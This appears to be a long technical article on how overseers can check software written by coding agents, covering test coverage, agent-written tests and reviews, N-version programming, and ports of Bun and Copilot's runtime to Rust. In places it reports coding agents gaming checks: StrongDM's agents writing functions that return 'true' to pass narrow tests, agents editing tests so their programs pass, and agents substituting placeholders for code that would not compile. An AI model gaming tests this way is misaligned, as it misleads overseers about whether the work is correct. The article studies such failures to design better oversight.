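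Even a heavily tested program can contain code that its tests have run only a few times. According to *Sysyphuzz*, coverage of the Linux kernel has plateaued after years of fuzzing by Google, but blocks of code there run fewer than 30 times on average. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, a block that has run 30 times without a failure could still fail on up to 9.5% of its runs.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks the result. A compiler test that looks only for a shift instruction in the output counts fully towards coverage, but mutation testing would reveal its weakness, because the test would still pass if a planted fault made the compiler emit a shift by the wrong distance.

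Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) call mutation testing the gold standard for judging tests, and note that it subsumes various measures of coverage. They reason that tests that miss planted faults can be expected to miss real ones too. This is a good reason to distrust a suite with a low score, but a high score is harder to interpret. The planted faults are mostly small changes to existing code, while many real faults are omissions, such as the checks for invalid programs that CCC's agents never wrote, which leave no code to change.

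An agent's tests could detect every planted fault and still share the agent's mistake, so a high score also doesn't show that the expected answers are right. Some planted faults don't change the program's behaviour, so no test can detect them, and somebody has to identify them.

An overseer can better judge how well the checks work by trying them on real bugs, as Alive2 was tested on known LLVM bugs. An agent team's history contains hundreds of bugs that the agents have already fixed. The overseer could put some of them back, one at a time, and count how many the current checks catch, leaving out the tests that agents wrote in response to those bugs. The sample would still contain only bugs that somebody had found.

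### When the inputs change

Bishop and Povyakalo calculated how the bound changes when the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in testing. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of input, but only six of them use the third kind. If the system's real inputs have the same mix as the tests, the 95% bound is one failure in 1,000.

Suppose the third kind makes up 10.2% of real inputs instead of 0.2%. Six clean tests are too few to rule out a failure rate of 39% on that kind, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. The bound on the overall failure rate is now about 40 in 1,000, although the program and the test results haven't changed. Another 300 clean tests of the third kind would have kept it to about 2 in 1,000, so a little extra testing of rare inputs protects against a wrong guess about how people will use the software.

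The mix of inputs is harder to estimate for new software, because it has no users to observe. An overseer replacing an old system can sample the inputs that system receives, but the overseer of a new product must guess at first, and the mix may change once people discover what the product can do.

An attacker can choose which inputs to send, so they need not follow any such mix. In the same example, an attacker could send only inputs of the third kind, which raises the bound to 39%. The tests give no bound for a kind of input that nobody tested.

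Even thorough random testing of the right kind of input gives little protection against an attacker. Suppose a program fails on just one of the 4,294,967,296 possible values of a 32-bit number. A run of 200,000 random values has about a 0.005% chance of including that value, so the run will almost certainly be clean, and the rule of three will correctly imply that failures on random inputs are rare. But an attacker who knows the value can make the program fail every time by sending it.

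*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that a Good–Turing estimate can still describe the risk from an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. The estimate doesn't cover an attacker who finds the faulty value by reading the source code, or one who put the fault there.

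## Can agents check the work of other agents?

An overseer with little time will want agents to test the software as well as build it. Whether that works depends on how well agents can test, and on whether the testing agent's mistakes are independent of the building agent's.

Suppose a builder misreads 10% of the rules in a specification, and a checker also misreads 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same rule only 1% of the time, so the checker can catch most of the builder's errors. If they always misread the same rules, the checker catches none of those errors, even though it still misreads only 10% of the rules.

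### Telling an agent to test

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), the programmer Dan Luu reported the effect of simply naming a testing method to coding agents. Codex agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a decoder for the Zstd compression format from its published specification. They had no internet access and never saw the tests used to evaluate their programs.

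Luu compared 26 versions of the prompt. One gave no advice about testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as fuzzing or Lean. Another included the instruction "Make no mistakes". Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two effort levels and scored it by the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

No technique did much better than giving the agents no advice, which scored above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no advice, but Luu attributes this to chance and warns against reading much into the order of the results. Another comparison, on the email protocol IMAP with 40 runs per prompt, gave similar results.

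The agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and used the named method superficially:

| Prompt | What the agents did in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Differential testing | None wrote two complete programs to compare. When they wrote a part twice, they tended to put the same bug in both. |
| Fuzzing | Most sent random bytes, which a decoder rejects at once. Ten runs generated well-structured inputs, and five of those found real bugs. |
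| QuickCheck | In 63 runs, the agent checked only one property. |
| Verus, a proof tool for Rust | Agents proved simple facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. Some theorems only restated their own assumptions. |
| Kani, another proof tool for Rust | One run found a significant bug and fixed it. |

Many of the ordinary tests used inputs that could not reveal a mistake. Zstd stores some bits in reverse order, for example, and agents often forgot to reverse them. Some tests used a sequence that reads the same in both directions, such as 1001, so faulty programs passed.

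Another common mistake was in a formula that adds 32,512 to a number built from two bytes. Many agents used a bitwise "or" instead of addition, which gives the right answer only when the two numbers have no binary 1s in the same position. When the two bytes form 256, the correct result is 32,768, but the "or" gives 32,512. Agents told to use an SMT solver proved facts about this calculation and still coded it incorrectly.

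Luu also wrote short instructions telling agents to list likely mistakes and choose inputs that would expose them. These instructions got the highest score, but not in the way Luu intended, because agents almost never followed the advice to work out risky results again in a fresh session. One agent correctly identified the bit order as a risk, but tested it with a sequence that reads the same backwards, which could not show whether the order was reversed.

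In Luu's experience, agents write much better tests once someone has looked at their first attempt and added a few sentences of advice. The experiment did not test this. If Luu is right, a person who knows how to test still has to be involved, even if they read none of the program.

### Telling an agent to find bugs

Agents have done better when finding bugs was their whole task. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that reads a Python module and its documentation, proposes properties the code should have, and tests them. The agent then considers whether a failing test is itself wrong, or whether a passing test checks anything worthwhile. In one run, it noticed that it had wrapped a test in code that hid every error, and it found a bug after removing that code.

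Researchers used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 to look for bugs in about 100 popular packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 of these and judged that 56% described real bugs and 32% described real bugs worth reporting.

Of the 50 bug reports sampled, 22 were false, although *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), the paper behind the project, says there were few false alarms. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) says the sample came from the 80% of reports a model had ranked highest, so the share of real bugs among all 984 may be lower. Ranking helped, since 86% of the top-scoring reports were valid.

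One real bug was in NumPy, a numerical library. A function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, so the researchers wrote their own, which NumPy's developers accepted. Another report was about a function for calculating the date of Easter, which sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. That function's developers replied that this was intended, because the function supports more than one calendar.

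In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) describes having agents write a fuzzer for ptxas, Nvidia's compiler for its graphics processors, in May 2026. He never read the fuzzer's code. In three days the fuzzer found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, though some probably shared a cause. By comparison, he and an earlier model spent a few weeks in January on a fuzzer for part of LLVM and found five bugs.

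He then had Claude run 50 agents at a time to read LLVM's source code and look for bugs. They reported one every four minutes in the part for AMD's graphics processors, and almost two a minute in the part for x86 processors. This cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, while a few days of fuzzing had cost around $1,000.

Each of the fuzzer's findings came with a program that demonstrably went wrong. The agents that read the code relied on their own judgement, which was sometimes mistaken, and the bugs they found were less serious on average. However, one of the 30 or so that Lebar had examined was very serious. LLVM could split an atomic write, which must be visible to the rest of a program either completely or not at all, into two ordinary writes. This would corrupt data only occasionally, so it would be hard to find with a fuzzer. Lebar says that with enough money he would skip the fuzzer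 next time. That seems premature, because he had checked so few of the hundreds of reports.

### Judging whether code is right

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that the best reviewing agent, which used Claude Opus 5, included 71.9% of known bugs among its top five findings. It did worse on a company's own large projects, where finding bugs more often required specialist knowledge or evidence from running the program. A checker also has to recognise correct code, but the 71.9% figure doesn't measure how often the agent raised false alarms.

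*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. The score was

J = share of wrong code rejected − share of correct code rejected

None of the ten models scored above 0.15, on a scale where a perfect reviewer would score 1 and one that rejected code at random would score 0. Seven lenient models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Reviewers with more information might do better, but an overseer shouldn't treat one agent's approval of another's code as strong evidence that the code is correct.

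### Why agents look both good and bad at testing

These results are mostly compatible, because they measure different things. Suppose a program has ten bugs, and a checker has a 70% chance of finding each one independently. It will find seven on average, which would look impressive in a bug hunt. But it will find all ten only about 3% of the time, and Luu's score required a program to pass every test. Lebar's agents were still reporting bugs at the same rate when he stopped them, so their hundreds of reports don't show what share of the bugs they had found.

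The results of a bug hunt also don't show how much effort was wasted. If an agent tests a thousand trivial properties and one important one, only the important one produces a bug report. Maaz and colleagues conclude that models are particularly good at identifying what should be true of a piece of code, but Luu's agents often chose trivial properties, even though they used a much newer model. Both findings can be true if agents find some useful properties but can't be relied on to find the most important ones in a particular program.

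The instructions differed too. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes an agent assigned to find a specific class of dangerous bugs in zlib, a compression library. The agent decided that reading such well-reviewed code would waste effort, so it built a set of fuzzers and found several bugs. Trail of Bits credits the result partly to a strict definition of what counted as a finding. For example, when the agent caused a crash that was extremely unlikely in real use, it recorded it and moved on. Luu's agents tested a similar kind of program, but their prompts named a method without explaining what would count as using it well.

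Luu's agents were also checking their own work, so a misreading of the specification could end up in both the code and the tests.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Researchers studied shared mistakes long before coding agents existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The usual argument for its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

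In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

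The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they failed independently, the chance that none of them failed on a given input would be

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

where p₁ to p₂₇ are their individual failure rates. If P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates, this should have happened on about 126 of the million inputs. It happened on 1,255, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

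The effect could be strong. In one pair, a program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

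Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programs were small, that the students who wrote them had followed no rigorous development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, and that the critics had not tested for independence in their own experiments. A NASA study of 20 programs, written with a method close to the one the critics recommended, also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in that study. The complaint about size is fairer, since the programs had at most about 1,000 lines.

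Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but much less than theory predicted. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a majority of three would have failed on about one.

### The same experiment with agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five coding agents, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

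The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, while the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 3.

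Changing the programming language did not prevent shared faults. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, in 81 the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Shared failures were also common between different agents.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues call strong evidence for using several versions. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times.

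When a checker works out the expected answer to a test, it is in effect writing a small part of the program again. These experiments suggest that it will sometimes repeat the builder's mistake, even if it never sees the builder's code.

### Starting the checker afresh

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested whether an agent that has not seen the builder's conversation writes better tests than the builder. They used three small Python services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote its own tests. Other agents then wrote further tests, some from the specification alone and some with access to the code. The researchers planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs:

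| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected | Tests that wrongly rejected correct code |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model in a fresh session, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model in a fresh session, specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model in a fresh session, specification first, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| A model from another company, specification first, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

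Before the experiment, Sion and April registered a prediction that the two-step check by the same model would beat the builder's tests. The check detected 11 of the faults more often than the tests did and one less often, with no difference on the other 34. A result this lopsided would be unlikely if neither had an advantage (p = 0.006, corrected for testing two hypotheses).

The builder understood the rules but did not test all of them. For example, the payment service used idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from charging someone twice. Each key had to belong to the user, so that it would still work if they logged out and back in. The builder's code did this correctly, but its tests never checked it, so they missed a planted fault that tied the key to a single login session.

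The benefit may not come entirely from the fresh session. The checking agents did a lot of extra work, and those that saw the code also received up to six small planted faults their tests had missed, so they could add tests for them. The builder got no such help, and a fairer comparison would give it the same extra time and feedback. The advantage also came only from the documents and booking services, as both sets of tests did equally well on equipment loans.

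Luu's results for fresh sessions are less encouraging. Among runs where the prompt told agents to audit their code, the 42 that used a separate agent for the audit scored worse than the rest. Luu notes that agents may have used a separate agent mainly when they were already struggling, so this is weak evidence against separate audits.

Sion and April could not test whether a checker catches a builder's real mistakes, because every program the builder finished was correct. In the two-step condition, the checks blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Most of these blocks came from a bug in the researchers' software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. One builder noticed the problem and refused to change its code. When those tests were run properly, the checks still blocked 8 of the 15 programs.

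Even rare errors in tests matter when a single failed test can stop a release. If a checker writes 100 tests and each has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, there is about a 50% chance that at least one is wrong. Sion and April could identify wrong tests by running them on a correct reference program. An overseer of new software has no such program, so somebody must compare each disputed test with the specification.

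### Hiding the code from the checker

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for short programs known to be faulty. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program.

Starting a new conversation did not help if the model could still see the code. When it had the code, the model made little use of the description, which raised detection by only about two percentage points. The models were mostly small, but *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also found that models shown buggy code often write tests that accept the bug.

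In Sion and April's study, by contrast, agents that saw the code did slightly better than those that saw only the specification, probably because the builder's code was correct and so could not mislead them. An overseer doesn't know in advance whether the code is correct, so the safest order is for a checker to write tests from the specification and lock them, then see the code and add more tests. Agents that worked in this order also detected the most faults in the study.

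The first step also helps agents notice gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents specification. Agents that started from the specification alone often asked about two of them, including whether an empty idempotency key was valid. The builder and the agents that saw the code from the start never asked about either.

The second step matters because the hard cases are difficult to identify before the code exists. When Luu told agents to write tests before the program, they wrote twice as many tests but often missed the hard cases, and their programs did worse.

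### Does a different model help?

Evidence is mixed on whether a model from another company is a more independent checker. In Sion and April's study, GPT-5.5 detected no more faults than the builder's own tests, and significantly fewer than Claude in a fresh session. It also used about half as many tokens as Claude, so it may have done less work. The study compared only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effects of independence and ability.

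*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared all four pairings of Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, with one writing a program and the other reviewing and revising it:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code. Claude's reviews helped Codex, but Codex's reviews made Claude's work worse. Codex also gained almost as much from reviewing its own programs as from Claude's reviews.

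Adding a review by a second model may still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude, ten of which were code. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors.

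An overseer who can afford only one checker should choose the strongest available, even if it is the same model as the builder. A different model is a reasonable choice for a second checker, but its agreement with the first should not count as fully independent evidence.

### What the checker is rewarded for

Sion and April also recommend separating the checker's incentives from the builder's. A checker rewarded when software ships has a reason to approve it. They add that the builder's system should not be able to start, configure or stop the checker. Both rules make sense, since agents have edited tests to make their own programs pass, but the experiment tested neither.

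Rewarding a checker for finding faults has the opposite risk. In the runs where Luu asked for an audit, 151 of the 152 agents that carried one out claimed to have found a problem. The resulting changes added substantially to the cost without clearly improving the programs.

An overseer can depend less on a checker's motives by asking for evidence that anyone can rerun, such as an input that makes the program fail and the rule the program breaks. A report of no faults is harder to verify, but the overseer can plant faults without telling the checker, as Sion and April did, and see how many it reports.

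## How well do compiler-testing methods work on other software?

An input that makes a program fail is good evidence of a bug only if someone can tell that the result is wrong and can reproduce it. Both are easy with a compiler, but much of what agents build is harder to check. The methods need four things:

- a specification or reference exact enough to show that an output is wrong
- inputs that a program can generate in large numbers
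- runs that give the same result every time
- outputs that a program can observe and compare

Some kinds of software meet these needs much better than others. The table includes a ported runtime, a program that runs other programs and has been translated into a different programming language.

| Software | Specification or reference | Generated inputs | Repeatable runs | Observable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
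| Compiler | Good: a language standard and rival compilers | Good, once someone has written a generator | Good | Good |
| Database | Fair: rival products interpret some queries differently | Good | Good with one user, fair with many at once | Good |
| Ported runtime | Good: the old version | Fair: realistic files and network traffic are hard to generate | Fair: timing can affect results | Fair: memory use and speed need separate checks |
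| New web service | Poor: often only a description in ordinary language | Fair: single requests are easy, but realistic series are harder | Fair: results can depend on the time and on outside services | Fair: some effects occur in other companies' systems |
| New user interface | Poor | Fair: random clicks are easy, but people rarely click at random | Fair | Poor: a program can't easily tell whether people understand the screen |

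An overseer can improve some of these ratings, for example by replacing a web service's real clock and network with simulated ones so that its runs are repeatable. It is much harder to make up for a missing specification.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A port has an advantage over a new product because the old program shows what the port should do. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* argues that existing code is the most faithful specification of a product because users and engineers deal with it every day.

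Jarred Sumner originally wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this caused many of Bun's crashes, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that contains them. In May 2026, agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig (not counting comments) into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so he has an interest in the project's success.

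Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Agents then recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 agents worked at once.

Each agent that wrote code had at least two others reviewing it. The reviewers worked in separate sessions and had instructions to assume that the change was wrong. They received only the change, except in the trial, where they also compared the Rust files with the Zig originals. In one case, a reviewer caught a bug in code that compiled without errors. The code gave a block of memory to a library, but Rust would have released the block before the library used it. Sumner doesn't say how many bugs the reviewers caught or missed, and other evidence on separate reviewers is mixed, so it is hard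 to know how much they contributed.

The tests are easier to assess. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests worked whether Bun was written in Zig or Rust. The suite had 60,624 tests on Linux, which made 1,386,826 checks, and it made about a million checks on Windows. When the full suite first ran on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed that they were running.

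The agents could see these tests and reworked the code until it passed, which weakens the evidence. But the suite predated the port, so the agents had not written it to fit their own mistakes. Sumner also read much of the Rust code beside the Zig original, and spent most of the 11 days checking the agents' output. At one point, agents were substituting placeholders for functions that wouldn't compile. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

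### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One of them, in simplified form, was:

```text
assert(add_file() == 0);          // Zig
debug_assert!(add_file() == 0);   // Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always runs the call to `add_file`, but Rust removes the whole line from release builds, the versions that users receive, so the program never adds the file. The fault didn't affect debug builds, which developers use while working on a program, so an overseer should test the release build.

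In another case, Bun was reading text in a format with two-byte units. When the data ended with an extra byte, the Zig version ignored it and the Rust version crashed. Running both versions on random files of such text would probably have exposed the difference quickly, because about half of the files would have had an odd number of bytes. Ladybird's developers compared the old and new versions this way when they ported part of the browser's JavaScript engine.

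A third fault appeared only in large projects. An agent had used 64 as a temporary value where the Zig code had 2,048, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. A comment beside the number marked it as temporary, so a person reading it would have had a good chance of noticing the problem, whereas a test would have needed hundreds of thousands of long file names to expose it.

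### Bun in production

Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change, apart from a 10% faster start on Linux. Prisma, a database company, took a script that had exposed a memory leak and ran it on both versions. On the Zig version, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds and kept growing until the system stopped the program. On the Rust version, it peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Prisma's result is useful outside evidence about a fault that comparing ordinary outputs would miss.

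Sumner's team also began fuzzing every parser in Bun around the clock. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes.

The count of 19 faults dates from before the first stable release in Rust, which *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) announced on 20 August. For an update two weeks later, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) lists 202 fixes, at least nine of them for things that had worked before version 1.4.0. For example, some web requests timed out too early, and some downloads could lose their last part. The notes don't list how many of these nine faults came from the port. Version 1.4 also changed how Bun manages memory and added many features, and any of these changes could have caused the faults.

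Some users had a harder time. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) describes an upgrade to version 1.4.4 that broke a developer's code in four places. Some of these breakages may have been deliberate, since Bun had published a list of incompatible changes. Shortly before the release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about missed dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision). In one month, a bot had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. Piirainen also doubted that the port had made Bun's memory handling safe. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler doesn't enforce all its usual rules. Sumner says 78% of those blocks are a single line, and expects the share of unsafe code to fall.

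Bun's port to Rust seems to have succeeded, but under unusually good conditions. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says that anyone copying the approach needs an extremely thorough test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Many companies with old software to replace have neither such a test suite nor such an engineer.

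### Replacing a program piece by piece

GitHub moved more gradually when it translated the runtime behind Copilot, its coding assistant, from TypeScript into Rust. The runtime manages the agents' sessions, tools and calls to models. According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), the engineer Stephen Toub led the translation, which produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Coding agents wrote most of the new code, for roughly $120,000.

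InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. The team used automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. An interface between the two languages let the new Rust code work alongside the remaining TypeScript code.

This arrangement makes faults easier to locate, because if a program stops working after a pull request replaces one piece, the fault is probably in that piece. Carlini got a similar benefit when he built Linux from a mixture of files compiled by GCC and CCC. Gradual replacement also puts each piece into real use before the agents have translated everything, although users may then be the ones who find the faults.

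Human review can't have been as thorough as it is for ordinary changes. Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. Reading them carefully, at 200 lines an hour, would have taken 4,000 hours, enough to occupy seven people full-time for the whole project. If the 128 pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged 6,250 lines each, or about 31 hours of reading.

By late August, GitHub (2026) was running Copilot's command-line tool on the Rust runtime, while leaving the tool's terminal interface in TypeScript.

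### A new product with no reference

StrongDM's AI team had no old version of its user-permissions software to copy. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) calls the team's approach a software factory. The team's three engineers banned people from writing or reviewing code, but people still write the specifications and help shape the tests.

The agents soon cheated, in some cases by writing functions that returned "true" for any input, which was enough to pass narrow tests. McCarthy's team responded with "scenarios", which describe a user carrying out a complete task. Like held-out tests, scenarios are often kept where the agents can't access them.

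A model then judges how well the software handled each scenario. The team's measure, satisfaction, is

runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

McCarthy uses a rate instead of pass or fail because much of the software itself contains AI agents, so it can behave differently each time it runs and may have several acceptable results.

The product must also work with outside services such as Slack and Okta, which manages employees' logins. Testing against the real services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so agents built working copies of six of them. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures it couldn't safely cause in a live service.

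The strongest argument for this approach is that it replaces code review with extensive evidence of how the software behaves. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside quality assurance team, which is expensive but very effective. Agents built the copies from the services' public documentation, and the team required the copies to work with widely used client libraries, which other programs use to communicate with those services. The libraries provide some independent check on the copies, since a copy that handled a basic command incorrectly would probably fail with a library that StrongDM's agents hadn't written.

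### When the builder, judge and copies share a mistake

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that similar models write the software, judge it and build the copies of services used to test it, so all three may have the same blind spots. It also says no human wrote the tests, which seems too strong because people help shape the scenarios. But even a well-chosen scenario won't reveal a fault in the software if the copied service has the same fault.

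Suppose a real service returns at most 200 employees at a time, with a link to the next page, but the agents that build the product and the agents that build the copy of the service all assume that it returns everyone at once. When a company asks the product to remove access for 250 former employees, every scenario passes against the copy. With the real service, 50 people keep their access. Testing the copy with a client library that follows links to further pages wouldn't reveal the error, because a complete list without a link looks like a valid final page.

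An overseer could look for such mistakes with ordinary differential testing, sending the same requests to the copy and the real service and checking the copy's replies against the real service's. This would take far fewer requests than running every scenario on the real service, but somebody would have to include a company with more than 200 employees in the tests.

The judge's errors can distort the satisfaction score. If 80% of runs are good, and the judge accepts 95% of the good runs and half of the bad ones, the score will be 86%. The score also counts every failure equally. If one run in 10,000 gives a stranger access to a company's files, the score can still be 99.99%, although few customers would accept that failure rate in a security product. Serious failures need separate tests that the software must always pass.

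McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores or failure rates for the finished software. Willison saw working demonstrations, which show that the team could build the system quickly but not how reliable its products are. The main argument for the factory is therefore its design, whereas Bun has a public record of bugs and fixes. According to Stanford Law School, customers couldn't do much with a satisfaction score anyway, because there is no industry standard for what score is high enough.

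### Payments that may be retried

Some checks from compiler testing still work on a new service if somebody can state exactly what must stay true. Suppose agents build a service that charges customers' cards through an outside payment company. Each purchase has a key, and the customer's app sends the same request again, with the same key, if it gets no reply. The service handles each request in three steps:

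1. Look up the key, and stop if it is already on record.
2. Ask the payment company to charge the card.
3. Record the key.

If the service crashes between steps 2 and 3, the app tries again, and the service finds no key and charges the card a second time. If steps 2 and 3 are swapped, a crash between them leaves a purchase on record that nobody has paid for. A better design also sends the key to the payment company, if the company can use it to recognise a repeated request.

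Several methods could expose these faults without anyone working out the correct result for each test:

| Method | Check |
|---|---|
| Random generation | Create random series of purchases, refunds and retries, with crashes and lost replies at random points |
| Metamorphic testing | Run a series again with some requests repeated, and check that the final charges are the same |
| Invariant | Check that the payment company's total matches the total on the service's records |
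| Differential testing | Compare the results with those of a short, slow program that handles one request at a time |

The tester would need a copy of the payment company's service that can lose replies on command, like the copies StrongDM's agents built.

Timing needs a separate check. If two copies of a request arrive almost together, their six steps can occur in 20 orders. In 18 of them, both requests look up the key before either records it, so the service charges the card twice. The other two are safe because one request finishes before the other starts. Testers will never see this fault if they send one request at a time, but they should find it almost immediately if they control the order of the steps.

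All of these checks assume that a new key means a new purchase. Suppose a customer presses "Pay" for a £40 ticket, sees nothing happen, restarts the app and presses "Pay" again. The app creates a new key for the second attempt. The service charges £40 for each key, as its specification requires, so a customer who wanted one ticket pays £80 for two.

Another customer who wants two tickets could send exactly the same requests. The first customer should be charged £40 and the second £80, so no program that receives only these requests can charge both correctly. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the program satisfies its specification, but one of the assumptions about the world is false. Someone who knows how customers behave has to notice this and choose a fix, perhaps having the app ask before it makes a second identical payment.

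## Which faults do all these methods miss?

A wrong assumption about the world caused the customer to pay twice for one ticket. Other faults can remain even when the assumptions and the specification are right. Some kinds of bad code are hard for any program to measure, and a deliberately planted fault may appear only on an input that no tester will try.

### Qualities without an automatic judge

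Regehr knows of no good automatic way to measure a program's architecture (how its parts fit together), how easy it is to maintain, or how much needless complexity and duplication it contains. Correctness and speed are fairly easy to measure. He calls any tool that can judge an agent's work automatically an "executable oracle". He argues that overseers should measure everything they can, because nobody can rely on agents to do part of a job well if they are free to do it badly.

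In one case, an agent that was asked to add code to LLVM also wrote an elaborate system for coordinating several threads. LLVM uses only one thread, so the system was useless, but a test of the program's output would still have passed.

Much of security has the same problem. Fuzzers find crashes, but Regehr notes that they may miss misuse of an encryption library. If a program encrypted every file with the same easily guessed key, the files would still decrypt correctly, and a round-trip test would pass.

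### Measures that oppose each other

Even a quality that tools can measure may have a trivial solution. Regehr's remedy is to add a second measure that the trivial solution fails. He tried this on the part of a compiler that works out what it can know about a number before the program runs. Suppose the program calculates x × 2 and the compiler knows nothing about x. In binary, the result must end in 0. For a four-digit result, an agent's code might give any of these answers:

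| Answer | Sound (every digit it gives is right)? | Precise (it gives every digit it can)? |
|---|---|---|
| ???? | Yes | No |
| 0000 | No, since x could be 3, which gives 0110 | It gives all four |
| ???0 | Yes | Yes |

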